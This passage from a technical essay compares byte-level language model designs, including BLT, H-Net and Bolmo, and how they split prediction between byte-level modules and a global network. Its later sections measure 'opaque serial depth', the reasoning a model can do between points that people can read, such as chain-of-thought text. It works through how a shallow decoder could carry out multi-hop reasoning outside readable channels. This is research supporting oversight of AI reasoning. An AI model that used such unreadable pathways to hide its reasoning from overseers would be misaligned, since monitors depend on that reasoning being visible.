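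The gap between H-Net's skip path and its global network is wider at the points where the networks meet. H-Net widens a byte vector from 1,024 to 2,048 numbers by appending 1,024 learned numbers that are the same for every patch. On the way back, it keeps the first 1,024 numbers and drops the rest. So only 1,024 numbers per patch vary on entry, and only 1,024 return to the decoder, compared with about 4,800 on the skip path.

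A two-stage H-Net has a skip path at each stage. For each innermost patch of 6.9 bytes at the XL scale, the outer path carries about 7,100 numbers. The middle path carries another 3,500 if the smaller patches average their target of three bytes. The two paths together carry about five times the innermost network's width of 2,048 (calculated).

In BLT, the ratio falls as the models grow, from 2.7 at 400M to 1.4 at 8B. Longer patches raise it, and eight-byte patches at the 8B dimensions would give 2.5.

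A channel's width is a poor measure of how much useful information it carries. At 16 bits per number, the 5,760 values in BLT 8B could store about 92,000 bits, but each patch adds at most 36 bits of new text. The rest is repetition and the results of computation. Neighbouring byte vectors also overlap heavily, because they summarize nearly the same window. The global outputs are computed from the same text, but through 32 layers instead of the encoder's one, so they can contain results that the encoder could not compute. A wide skip path could therefore carry mostly spelling and recent wording.

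Conversely, a narrow channel can carry important information if training rewards it. Bolmo's boundary predictor looks one byte ahead when it processes a prompt, so the position of a boundary reveals one bit about the next byte. Minixhofer and colleagues were concerned that end-to-end training would lead the predictor to encode the whole next byte in the boundary score, a 16-bit number, and so pass it to the decoder. They trained the predictor to reproduce a tokenizer's boundaries instead.

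### Decoders confined to one patch

A decoder needs the earlier bytes of the current patch, but it doesn't need direct access to older patches. MegaByte, in its basic form, has no such access. The local network of Yu and colleagues processes each patch as a separate short sequence, with this input for byte $p$ of patch $k$:

$$u_{k,p} = W g_{k,p} + E(x_{k,p-1})$$

$g_{k,p}$ is the part of the global output assigned to that byte, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $E(x_{k,p-1})$ is the embedding of the byte before it. The first byte of a patch gets a fixed filler vector instead of an embedding. With eight-byte patches, at most seven bytes bypass the global network, and all earlier bytes have to pass through it.

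Hwang and colleagues place the Multiscale Byte Language Model (2025) in the same family, although it can use Mamba layers in its outer stages. Recurrent layers create a bypass only if their state carries over from one patch to the next, so a design that restarts that state at each patch would be as confined as MegaByte.

MegaByte predicts less well than the later designs. Pagnoni and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to its fixed patches, so the gap doesn't show that confining the decoder hurts prediction. A version of H-Net with fixed six-byte patches scored 0.780 BPB, compared with 0.755 for the version that cuts at spaces. This supports their explanation, because the fixed-patch version did worse even though it kept its skip path and recurrent layers. It remains unclear how much a confined decoder would hurt a model with well-placed patches, and the effect may be small.

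The table compares five designs. All of them also read written bytes back in. Reach and widths are arithmetic.

| Design | Skip path | Decoder's route across patch borders | Furthest reach of that route | Numbers per patch (skip path / global stream) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT 8B | decoder starts from the encoder's vectors | attention, 512-byte window | about 3,000 bytes | 5,760 / 4,096 |
| SpaceByte (rebuilt) | encoder's vectors added to the global output | attention, 1,024-byte window | about 8,200 bytes | 4,600 / 1,536 |
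| H-Net XL | encoder's vectors pass through a matrix and are added | Mamba-2 state | no fixed limit, but fades | 4,800 / 2,048 |
| Bolmo 7B | encoder's vectors pass through a matrix and are added | mLSTM state | no fixed limit, but fades | 18,000 / 4,096 |
| MegaByte (basic form) | none, only embeddings of bytes in the current patch | none | current patch only | no encoder vectors |

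## How much of the prediction do the byte-level modules perform?

The capacity to bypass the global network matters only if trained models use it for prediction. The most direct test would be to remove the global output from a trained model and measure how much worse it predicts each byte. The evidence so far is less direct, but it suggests that the byte-level modules can predict most bytes without a new global output, largely because most bytes are easy to predict. In models converted from tokenizer-based ones, knowledge and coding skill clearly came with the global network's weights. It is much less certain how models trained from scratch divide the work between the global network and the byte-level modules.

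### Layers before and after the global network

Pagnoni and colleagues split ten byte-level layers between BLT's encoder and decoder in several ways, with and without the hash n-gram tables. The results table gives bits per byte on text like the training data, apparently for the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | BPB without n-gram tables | BPB with n-gram tables |
|---|---|---|---|
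| 5 | 5 | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| 3 | 7 | – | 0.824 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.850 | 0.822 |

Moving four layers from the encoder to the decoder, with about the same total computation, lowers the loss by 0.022 when the model has the lookup tables but raises it by 0.007 when it doesn't. A plausible explanation is that the encoder mainly recognizes short strings such as word fragments. When the tables already do most of this, a layer would help more after the global network, where it can combine the global output with the letters already written.

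The size of the effect is doubtful, however. The tables improve the 1 + 9 model by 0.028 and the 5 + 5 model not at all. With the tables, going from 1 + 9 to 3 + 7 worsens the result by 0.002, but going from 3 + 7 to 5 + 5 worsens it by 0.020. A gradual benefit from decoder depth would not produce such a jump. If each figure comes from a single training run, the run for the 5 + 5 model with tables may have been unusually bad. Without that row, the only evidence for the deeper decoder would be the difference of 0.002.

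Every model in the comparison has ten byte-level layers, so the comparison doesn't show how BLT would perform with two or twenty. It is also unclear what the decoder's layers do. They may convert the global output into bytes, or compute part of the prediction from recent bytes.

Cross-attention to the global output in every decoder layer improves BLT's predictions, but the benefit depends on the kind of text. Adding cross-attention to every decoder layer and the last encoder layer improves the result from 0.892 to 0.871 on web pages, from 0.833 to 0.823 on Wikipedia, and only from 0.446 to 0.443 on computer code. In the encoder, cross-attention helps slightly if each patch vector starts from the pooled bytes of its patch. With other starting vectors, it makes predictions worse (0.886 or 0.891 overall, against 0.866 with no cross-attention).

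If the global output already determined the next bytes, the decoder should need to read it only once. The gain from later reads might mean that the decoder's intermediate results affect which information it uses next. A simpler explanation is that a byte vector is too small to hold the whole global output. In the 1B model, a global output has 2,048 numbers and a byte vector has 1,024, so the decoder may need more than one read. All of these models use the global output, since the versions without cross-attention presumably add it to the byte vectors, as SpaceByte does.

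The kind of layer also mattered in H-Net, where Mamba-2 layers in the byte-level modules beat transformer layers with about as many parameters. *SOMBRERO* (Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues, 2026), a revision of H-Net, used more of these layers. After preliminary experiments, its 1-billion-parameter model was given seven each in the encoder and decoder, where Hwang and colleagues had used four. Its 2.2-billion-parameter model has ten wider layers in each. Calculations from the models' dimensions show that the byte-level layers grew about fourfold between the two models, while the global network grew only 2.3-fold. In BLT the global network grows faster than the byte-level modules, so designers don't agree that these modules matter less as models get larger.

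### A byte model without patches

Designers of hierarchical models decide in advance which layers run on bytes and which on patches. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead trained flat models, which run every layer on every byte and have no separate encoder or decoder. They then tested how much of a trained flat model with 1 billion parameters and 28 layers could run on patches, changing only the resolution at which some of the layers worked.

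A smaller model with 200 million parameters first divided the prompt into patches, starting a new one wherever its own prediction loss was high, for an average of about four bytes. The layers before the chosen range ran on bytes as usual. The vectors of each patch were then replaced by their average, and the layers in the range processed only these averages:

$$z_j = \frac{1}{|P_j|} \sum_{i \in P_j} h_i, \qquad \hat h_i = h_i + \Delta_{j(i)}$$

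Here $h_i$ is the vector of byte $i$ before the range of layers, $z_j$ is the average over patch $P_j$, and $\Delta_{j(i)}$ is the change that the layers in the range made to the vector of the latest completed patch. The model adds this change to each byte's own vector, then runs the remaining layers on bytes again. The arrangement resembles BLT, with a skip path around the middle section.

Performance depended heavily on the position of the range. It began to recover when the range started at about layer 17, and it stayed close to normal across tests of knowledge, character manipulation and image questions when the seven layers from 21 to 27, a quarter of the model, ran on patches. The same procedure badly damaged a comparable tokenizer-based model almost wherever Wang and colleagues applied it, so not every network has this tolerance.

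BLT's results suggest that a model trained to use patches can switch to them after far fewer byte-level layers than the roughly twenty this result seems to imply. BLT 8B has one such layer. BLT learns its pooling along with everything else, whereas the flat model had never trained on averaged vectors. The twenty layers therefore reflect how computation came to be distributed in this particular flat model.

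The test also applies mainly to reading, because Wang and colleagues compressed only the prompt and kept each generated byte as its own patch. They did not test the harder task of having a decoder generate several bytes from one global output.

Other evidence suggests that flat models form something like patches by themselves. When Wang and colleagues had their model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed, attention in the middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the words, and the model used each of these positions for several letters in a row. Summarizing local text and then computing on the summaries may therefore be a natural way to process bytes. In the flat model, though, the two stages overlap across many layers, and nothing forces the local work to end early.

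### Where the loss falls inside a patch

If the global network makes the hard decisions and the decoder completes the words, the hardest bytes should come immediately after a run of the global network. Neitemeier and colleagues introduced a measure of this, boundary enrichment:

$$B = \frac{\text{mean surprisal of the bytes predicted at patch starts}}{\text{mean surprisal of all bytes}}$$

Surprisal is the loss on a single byte. In H-Net and SOMBRERO, the global network runs on the first byte of each patch, so the measure scores the second byte, which is the first one that the decoder predicts with a new global output. A value of 1 means that these bytes are no harder to predict than others.

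The last column of the table is $B$ divided by the patch length, which is the share of the total loss that falls on bytes predicted with a fresh global output. The top four models use the same amount of computation per byte, and the bottom two use three times as much.

| Model | BPB | Bytes per patch | $B$ | Share of loss on bytes with a fresh global output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patches | 0.889 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% |
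| H-Net | 0.670 | 5.0 | 1.19 | 24% |
| H-Net with boundary term | 0.664 | 5.0 | 2.77 | 56% |
| SOMBRERO | 0.657 | 5.0 | 3.04 | 61% |
| H-Net, larger | 0.613 | 4.6 | 2.00 | 44% |
| SOMBRERO, larger | 0.613 | 4.6 | 3.13 | 68% |

In the smaller H-Net, three quarters of the loss falls on bytes that the decoder predicts from a global output at least one byte old. The average loss on those bytes is 0.64 bits each, compared with 0.32 for such bytes in SOMBRERO (arithmetic). The H-Net decoder must therefore predict many hard bytes between runs of the global network.

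Correcting this improved predictions surprisingly little. The third row adds one training term to H-Net, which raises the boundary score wherever the model gave the next byte a low probability. The share of the loss on freshly informed bytes more than doubled, but overall predictions improved by less than 1%, from 0.670 to 0.664. (The paper's text gives the improvement as 0.037, which doesn't match its results table.) Most of SOMBRERO's remaining gain appeared when Neitemeier and colleagues changed how the model smooths global outputs, before they added the boundary term. At the larger size, H-Net and SOMBRERO predicted equally well, although SOMBRERO still placed its patches much closer to the hard bytes.

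One explanation is that a global output a few bytes old is almost as useful as a new one. Another is that the encoder and decoder can predict many hard bytes themselves. Neitemeier and colleagues lean towards the second for their larger models, suspecting that stronger encoders and decoders make the global network less of a bottleneck. This is the clearest hint so far that byte-level modules do more than spell out words, but it is only a suspicion, and comparing total losses can't separate the two explanations.

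The fixed-patch result in the first row suggests the opposite. That model ran its global network as often as H-Net did, but without regard to difficulty, and did far worse. The gap of 0.22 is about nine times the gap Hwang and colleagues found between fixed patches and patches cut at spaces. The text and model sizes differed, but probably not enough to explain this, so something besides patch placement may have worsened this baseline's result.

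The share of the loss is also a poor measure of the share of the work, because loss is what remains unpredicted after all the computation. In the Mozart example, a model that has identified the composer gives "M" a high probability, so the byte adds almost nothing to the loss even though predicting it required most of the work. A byte's loss can also stay high because the byte was impossible to predict.

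Results from the flat models confirm that the pattern comes largely from the text. Wang and colleagues compared the loss on individual bytes in BLT 1B, H-Net XL and their own 1-billion-parameter model. They left five formatting characters out of H-Net's results because its training text probably contained few of them.

| Model | Bytes that cost at most 0.1 bits | Bytes that cost more than 4 bits |
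|---|---|---|
| Flat byte model, 1B | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| BLT 1B | 59.2% | 6.6% |
| H-Net XL, one stage | 55.8% | 7.5% |
| H-Net XL, two stages | 56.2% | 7.5% |

In BLT, the easiest 59% of bytes add at most 0.06 bits per byte of text to the loss, and the hardest 6.6% add at least 0.26 (both figures are calculated). A model with no division between local and global layers has nearly the same distribution. Most bytes are easy for any competent byte-level model to predict, so getting them right doesn't show that the local decoder has a special ability.

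### Writing on without a new global output

The decoder normally stops at the end of a patch and waits for the global network. Several methods for faster generation let the decoder, or a similar small module, continue past that point. Although designed for speed, these methods also test what a small module can predict when the latest global output is out of date.

Wang and colleagues provide a baseline for such a test. They used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few bytes and a large one checks them all in a single run. In a simulation on existing text, their 1-billion-parameter byte model accepted 90.6% of the bytes that a 200-million-parameter model drafted and 84.6% of those from a 50-million-parameter model. For tokens, the rates were 74.1% and 62.0%. Neither drafting model had a global network, and the smaller one had less than half as many parameters as the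 byte-level modules of BLT 8B.

The comparison is somewhat generous to BLT's decoder, because these drafting models are complete language models. The 200-million-parameter version has 16 layers and was trained on sequences of 8,192 bytes, whereas each layer of BLT's decoder attends to only the previous 512 bytes. Still, a decoder could predict most bytes correctly without using the global output, and a high acceptance rate alone is not evidence that the global output had already determined them.

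Kallini and colleagues let BLT's ordinary decoder draft past the patch boundary without further training. The decoder generates 8 or 16 bytes one at a time from the last available global output. The full model then runs once over the draft and keeps everything up to the first byte that differs from its own prediction. Patches in these models average four bytes, so a 16-byte draft covers about four patches.

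The method can't reduce task scores, because the check restores what the full model would have written, so the saving is more informative. Kallini and colleagues estimate that the method cuts memory traffic, the amount of model data the processor has to load, by up to 77%. A saving that large would be impossible if the full model rejected most drafts early, so the decoder must often continue correctly for some distance past the border.

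The acceptance rate can't be inferred from the saving. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the decoder has 160 million parameters, and the encoder and global network together have 2.85 billion. If ordinary BLT ran the global network exactly every four bytes, even perfect 16-byte drafts would save only 62% (calculated from the paper's cost formula). The larger saving must therefore come from cases where ordinary BLT ran the global network more often, or from longer drafts.

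These models also appear to lack the skip path. Kallini and colleagues describe a decoder that starts from plain byte embeddings instead of the encoder's vectors. Their formula for resource use is consistent with this, because it counts the encoder's runs together with the global network's, which leaves no encoder vectors for the bytes of an unfinished patch. If the description is exact, BLT can work without the encoder's context reaching the decoder directly, which is close to the fairer skip-path test suggested earlier. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 41.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing gives 25%. Measuring how much the skip path contributes would require comparing this model with an otherwise identical one that has the path restored.

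In a second method, BLT-D, the decoder learns to fill in a block of missing bytes from one global output, several bytes at a time. With blocks of four bytes, the 3-billion-parameter model nearly matched ordinary BLT on translation and programming tasks. With blocks of 16, it remained competitive at translation but fell behind at programming. One global output is apparently enough for several words of a translation. The weaker programming result is harder to interpret, because a single wrong character can make a program fail, while a translation with one wrong word still gets most of its score. Filling in several bytes at once also causes errors unrelated to how long ago the global output was computed, such as mixing "cat" and "dog" into "cag" or "dot".

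The BLT-D models also scored lower on multiple-choice tests. MMLU fell from 41.2% to 39.1% with 4-byte blocks, 38.3% with 8-byte blocks and 37.1% with 16-byte blocks. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 74.3% to 66.9% with 16-byte blocks. Kallini and colleagues ran these tests one byte at a time with regular global updates, so the losses come from training one model for two tasks rather than from using an old global output.

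*Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* comes closer to isolating the global output. Its 373-million-parameter model has an extra two-layer module that predicts the later bytes of a patch in parallel, without access to any of that patch's letters. The module receives the global output and the pooled encoder vector of the previous patch, and it can look back no further than that patch. Its correct predictions must therefore have been largely determined before the patch began, by the global output or the pooled vector.

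With three candidate bytes per step, the model accepted 46% to 52% of the candidates, depending on the task. Acceptance required only that the module assign its own prediction a probability of at least 0.9. A simpler set of prediction modules had higher acceptance rates, 58% to 65%, but produced worse text, so confidence is a weak indicator of correctness. In a sample of 100 steps with six candidates each, the model accepted 3.05 on average and all six in 15% of the steps. Training targeted patches of about three bytes, so the average accepted run was about one patch long.

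A stricter version checks the candidates against the ordinary next-byte decoder, so its output is guaranteed to match normal generation. Speed still rose by 29% to 37% when the number of candidates increased from three to seven or eight. Many of the confident predictions beyond the current patch were therefore also correct. This fits the intended design, in which the global output already contains much of the coming text and the decoder converts it into bytes. However, the model is small, and some of the correct predictions may have come from the pooled encoder vector.

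Pagnoni and colleagues found that BLT 8B scored higher on benchmarks when they lowered the entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, which makes the global network run more often. The decoder can evidently continue for a while from an old global output, but it doesn't fully make up for the lack of a new one, and the difference shows on tasks that require knowledge or reasoning.

### Global networks taken from token models

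The strongest evidence about which parts of the model its abilities come from is an experiment that used a separately pretrained global network. Pagnoni and colleagues initialized the global network of an 8-billion-parameter BLT with the weights of Llama 3.1, leaving out its token tables, and added a new encoder and decoder. They then trained the whole model on about 220 billion tokens' worth of text, setting the global network's learning rate to one tenth of the new modules' rate. They also trained a second BLT from scratch for the same amount of training.

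Scores are in percent. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks, and the other tests are multiple-choice. The last column shows how much the transplant closed the gap between the BLT trained from scratch and the original Llama 3.1, as a share calculated from the scores.

| Test | BLT from scratch | BLT from Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25.2 | 63.7 | 66.3 | 94% |
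| HumanEval | 7.3 | 34.2 | 37.2 | 90% |
| MBPP | 10.0 | 38.2 | 47.2 | 76% |
| HellaSwag | 72.2 | 76.1 | 80.7 | 46% |
| ARC-Challenge | 38.8 | 45.8 | 55.2 | 43% |
| ARC-Easy | 66.8 | 66.6 | 83.4 | none |
| PIQA | 78.2 | 77.4 | 80.7 | none |

The 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch did no better than guessing on MMLU. Since that whole model could not learn to pass the test from the available text, the new encoder and decoder, with about 140 million parameters, did not learn it by themselves. The ability came with the global weights, and the new modules only had to learn to supply the global network with usable patch vectors and turn its outputs into bytes.

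Llama 3.1 scored 83.4% on ARC-Easy, but its weights gave the converted model no advantage on that test. The new modules may have failed to pass on some of the global network's abilities, or the additional training may have overwritten them. Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that the method needs a better mixture of training text and better settings. The jump on MMLU may also overstate how much knowledge transferred. The model trained without Llama 3.1's weights answered two thirds of ARC-Easy's science questions correctly, so its chance-level result on MMLU may partly reflect trouble with the answer format, which Llama 3.1 could already handle, rather than a lack of knowledge.

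A transplant shows where an ability came from, but the ability may not stay there. Training updated every part of the converted BLT, so the byte-level modules could have taken over some functions if that improved predictions. Transplants also don't show which layers are responsible for an ability in a model whose parts are trained together from scratch. BLT can acquire the same kind of ability that way with more text, and an 8-billion-parameter BLT scored 57.4% on MMLU after training on about 1 trillion tokens' worth.

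Bolmo, the conversion of Olmo 3, required little further training. According to Neitemeier and colleagues, it was trained by distillation, meaning that it learned to imitate Olmo 3, and so inherited that model's higher-level abstractions. Both converted models began with a global network already trained to predict whole tokens, so at least at first their decoders needed to learn little beyond spelling.

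Bolmo also shows that the share of computation can be a misleading measure of how much the byte-level modules contribute to prediction. Its byte-level modules perform a larger share of the arithmetic than H-Net XL's, but most of Bolmo's ability predates them. H-Net XL's modules trained with the global network from the beginning, so they had more opportunity to learn part of the prediction task.

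## Could the byte-level modules carry out multi-step reasoning on their own?

Six decoder layers are probably enough to combine two facts from nearby text without help from the global network. A network that shallow seems unable to carry out a chain of more than about thirty dependent steps, even if trained only for that. Between these limits, whether it succeeds depends on what the steps are and how far apart the needed information is in the text.

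### Opaque serial depth

People can often follow a language model's reasoning because the model writes much of it down as a chain of thought, the text it produces before its answer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much a model could work out between two points that people can read. Steps are serial when each must wait for the one before it. A network can do millions of multiplications in parallel, but if a question describes Mozart without naming him, the network has to identify him before it can look up his birthplace.

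The definition treats a network as a circuit of simple gates, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers, for example, or applies a function to one. The depth of a function $f$ is then

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

where $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f$ and $P$ over the paths from input to output in such a circuit. Taking the shallowest circuit keeps a wasteful implementation from looking deep. A limit on the circuit's size rules out a giant table that lists the answer to every possible input. The user of the measure then marks certain nodes of the circuit as readable. For each readable node there is a depth, counted from the nearest readable nodes before it, and the largest of these depths is the opaque serial depth.

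Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate 4,490. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow each gate to do more and arrive at 1,954 for the same model. A single figure therefore means little, but comparisons made with one method are useful. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers of width $d$, in which each position can attend to $S$ others, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

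$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

The logarithms in the formula come from sums, because a circuit can add 512 numbers in nine rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. For BLT 8B without its cross-attention, the formula gives 70 for each byte-level layer and 77 for each global layer. The byte-level layers then contribute 490 of the total 2,954, or 17%. They make up 18% of the layers, so simply counting layers gives nearly the same result.

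The longest path through BLT 8B has 39 layers: one in the encoder, 32 in the global network and six in the decoder. The purely local path, which skips the global network, has seven. These limits apply to each byte the model writes. A vector in the decoder's fourth layer can use third-layer results from earlier bytes but not fifth-layer results, so longer text gives the decoder more material to process in parallel without adding depth.

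Including the separate entropy model would lengthen the chain to 14 + 32 + 6 = 52 layers, but that model passes on only patch boundaries, which anyone can list.

### What counts as readable

If people can read only the bytes, the longest unread stretch in BLT 8B is all 39 layers. If they could also read the vectors that enter and leave the global network, the longest stretch would be the 32 layers in between. If they could read the vectors at every global layer, the longest stretch would be the seven layers of the local path, because that path bypasses the global network.

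The table gives the same three counts for five models, calculated from the published numbers of layers, with each recurrent layer counted as one.

| Model | Only bytes readable | Global network's input and output also readable | All global layers also readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLT 8B | 39 | 32 | 7 |
| BLT 1B | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| SpaceByte (rebuilt) | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| H-Net XL | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| Bolmo 7B | 37 | 32 | 5 |

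SpaceByte has as many byte-level layers as global ones, so reading the layers inside its global network wouldn't shorten the longest stretch of unread layers. In the other models, it would remove most of that stretch. A BLT decoder that starts from plain byte embeddings, as Kallini and colleagues describe for their models, would have a local path one layer shorter.

The last two columns rest on the large assumption that people can read a vector of several thousand numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that nobody has a precise definition of "readable" and suggest two ways to judge it. One is to check whether the information at a node is enough to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to consider what training optimized the node for. For example, text from a model that learned to imitate human writing probably means roughly what it appears to mean.

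A text diffusion model shows how much can depend on this judgement. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate that its opaque serial depth is 608,016 if these intermediate states are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable. The corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, has 21,235. DiffusionGemma is thus either 28.6 times as deep or 1.1 times as deep. (The higher figure assumes all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut it to about a third.)

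Engels and colleagues tested which figure is more appropriate. They restricted each vector to the information in a few likely tokens, either the eight most probable or all those with a probability of at least 3%. Scores on programming, mathematics and science tests stayed the same. Most tokens that met the 3% cut-off were the one that finally appeared at that position, a similar one, or one that ended up nearby. Many of the top eight were hard to interpret, because the model often gave its first choice a very high probability and the other seven were more or less arbitrary. The vectors seem to contain mainly guesses about the text, which supports the lower figure for this model.

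The result doesn't carry over easily to BLT. DiffusionGemma computes each vector as a weighted average of token embeddings, which provides a natural way to translate it back into tokens. BLT has no fixed list of patches, so its patch vectors can't be translated the same way. Bolmo is a better candidate, because its patch vectors take the place of a tokenizer-based model's token vectors. The states that Engels and colleagues tested carry everything DiffusionGemma passes from one revision to the next, but in BLT, H-Net and Bolmo, even a perfect translation of the patch vectors would miss the information in the skip path.

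Sheffield and colleagues use a stricter criterion, which researchers can apply before training a model. To count as readable, a node must output text or another medium that people understand, and must have learned to do so by imitating such material. Its outputs must come from the vocabulary of that material, and the model must keep treating them as the same kind of data. Training must also not pass gradients (the signals used to adjust earlier layers) from later layers back through the node, because this would shape its outputs into whatever is most useful to those later layers.

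Patch vectors fail this test because they are continuous, have no vocabulary, and carry gradients during training from the decoder to the global network and on to the encoder. Even Bolmo's vectors fail, despite their origin. Bytes pass because the model learns them from human text and picks each one in a step that gradients don't pass through. The reader sees the whole sequence, so it doesn't matter that a single byte of a Chinese character is meaningless by itself. By this criterion, the opaque serial depth of BLT 8B is 39 layers, and interpreting its global stream can't lower that number.

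Sheffield and colleagues count DiffusionGemma as a deep model despite Engels and colleagues' results. They doubt that tools for interpreting hidden vectors can fully replace readable text, and expect such tools to work less well as models grow. The strict count is better for comparing designs that nobody has trained yet. For a trained model, it makes sense to also consider evidence about what its vectors contain.

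### What a few layers can compute

Depth limits how many reasoning steps a module can carry out, but a layer isn't the same as a step. The clearest results come from artificial tasks in which the number of steps is known.

The simplest form of multi-step reasoning is induction, or continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. If a document has mentioned "Xanthe Quill" and the model has just read "Xanthe Q", it should find the earlier "Xanthe Q" and copy the "u" that followed. A transformer usually needs two layers for this. In the first, each position records what came immediately before it. In the second, the last position attends to an earlier position whose record matches the current text. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) states the corresponding limit for a single layer. BLT's one-layer encoder may avoid this limit because the hash n-gram table gives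 each position a record of what preceded it before the first layer runs.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, extended the task to several lookups in a row. In their example, the string "baebcabebdea" ends in "a", and the previous "a" is followed by "b", so the answer after one hop is "b". The last "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the answer after two hops is "c". Each hop depends on the result of the one before, so $k$ hops would seem to need $k$ layers.

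They don't, because every position can work out its own next hop in advance. Once each position knows where one hop leads, it can ask the position it points to for that position's hop, and then knows where two hops lead. The next layer makes it four, and the one after that eight. Sanford and colleagues prove that this many layers are enough:

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

By this formula, six layers can handle up to 31 hops. If a standard conjecture about parallel computing holds, no transformer of modest size can handle $k$ hops with substantially fewer layers than the formula gives when $k$ is large.

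Sanford and colleagues found that small transformers learned the same shortcut in training. The models had 0.5 to 5 million parameters and were trained on strings of 100 symbols made from four letters. They managed up to four hops with four layers, eight with five, and 16, the highest number tested, with six. Their attention patterns corresponded to the pointers in the proof.

BLT's decoder has six layers and far more parameters, so in principle it could do the same. But its attention reaches back only 512 bytes per layer, and the doubling depends on long jumps. Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with this kind of sliding window needs $k$ layers for $k$ hops unless its window and vectors are large enough for the length of the text. BLT's probably are, so the theorem rules out little in practice. The more important restriction is that following a link between two passages more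 than 512 bytes apart takes at least two layers.

Following pointers is also an unusually convenient task for a transformer. A harder one is to keep track of objects while someone rearranges them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, trained transformers on sequences of shuffles of five objects, using the 60 shuffles that amount to an even number of swaps. After each shuffle the model had to give the combined effect of all the shuffles so far. The order matters, and every shuffle affects the result. Each model trained on 100 million sequences, and Merrill and Sabharwal recorded the longest sequence it could follow with at least 95% accuracy, taking the best of several runs. For models of width 512 the results fit the line

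$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of shuffles. Six layers therefore manage about 23 shuffles, nine layers about 36, and 24 layers, the most they tested, about 310 (calculated from the fit). The 32 layers of BLT's global network would reach about 1,000 if the line continued that far.

The number of shuffles a model can follow thus grows exponentially with depth but only logarithmically with width. In a second series of models, all with six layers, the fit was $n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7$, where $n$ is the number of shuffles and $w$ is the width. A six-layer model can follow about 30 shuffles at width 1,024, and would follow about 33 at BLT 8B's width of 1,280. To follow 100 shuffles, a six-layer model would need a width of about 840,000, whereas a model of width 512 would need about 16 layers. Both figures are calculated, and the first is far outside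 the range of the experiment. By this measure, the decoder of BLT 8B is no better at serial work than the nine-layer decoders of the smaller BLT models, and probably somewhat worse.

Proofs guarantee much less at this depth. Merrill and Sabharwal describe a transformer that can determine whether a path connects two points in a network, a task that resembles chaining logical inferences. Their construction handles up to 128 points with 32 layers, but it needs 20 layers for just two. It also uses about two million filler positions at the larger size, so it is weak evidence of what a language model would learn. The construction shows only that these depths are sufficient, so a six-layer network could still solve small cases by other means. The trained models followed 23 shuffles with six layers, while the same paper's construction for such tasks guarantees only one at that depth.

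These figures probably overstate what BLT's decoder can do. Each shuffle in the experiment was a single symbol, but a rearrangement written as text, such as "swap cups 2 and 4", takes about 20 bytes. Twenty-three of them would nearly fill the 512-byte window, and the decoder would first have to use a layer or more to assemble the words. The experimental models also had only one task to learn, whereas a byte-level decoder is trained to predict ordinary text. Because it can use the output of a much deeper network at every layer, training gives it little reason to learn computations that the global network could do instead.

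### A two-hop question in six layers

Suppose the text reads "Ida has the red box. The red box holds a pear. Ida's box holds a " and the next byte should be "p". Predicting that byte takes two hops, from Ida to the red box and from the red box to the pear. The text is 65 bytes long and fits easily into the decoder's window. Suppose also that the global output contains nothing about boxes or pears. The byte-level modules could still make both hops on their own.

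1. **Encoder and n-gram table.** The table supplies vectors for short strings. The "a" of "Ida" and the "d" of "red" already identify those words before the encoder's layer adds more context.
2. **Decoder layer 1.** Each position collects what it belongs to. The first "red" picks up "Ida" as the owner, the "p" of "pear" picks up "red" and "holds", and the final space picks up "Ida" and "holds".
3. **Decoder layer 2.** The final space searches for something that belongs to Ida and retrieves "red". This is the first hop.
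4. **Decoder layer 3.** It now searches for a position marked with both "red" and "holds", and retrieves "p". This is the second hop.
5. **Decoder layers 4 to 6.** These compare the result with other candidates and turn it into probabilities for the 256 possible bytes.

This schedule was worked out by hand, not observed in a trained model. It shows that the number of layers allows two hops, with room for one or two more. The order of the sentences can make the task easier. If the sentence about the pear came first, the module could retrieve the pear at "red" in Ida's sentence ahead of time, then find it from the final space in a single search. The same doubling lets six layers follow 16 pointers.

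Multi-step reasoning is harder for the decoder when the facts aren't in the text. To continue "The composer of the Magic Flute was born in ", the model has to recall Mozart and then Salzburg from its parameters. The title is 15 bytes long, longer than any string in the n-gram table, so a layer has to assemble it first. One feed-forward step could then supply Mozart and a later one Salzburg. The second fact must be stored in a later layer than the first, because information can't return to earlier layers. In a 32-layer network, a fact stored halfway up can still serve as the second step for many questions, but in a six-layer decoder, perhaps three layers are late enough to supply the second fact and early enough to leave layers for spelling it.

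Doubling doesn't help here either, because a position can't prepare a lookup for a name that the model hasn't yet recalled. However, a model that has stored the combined fact that the composer of The Magic Flute came from Salzburg can skip a hop by using memory instead of reasoning.

### Recurrent layers

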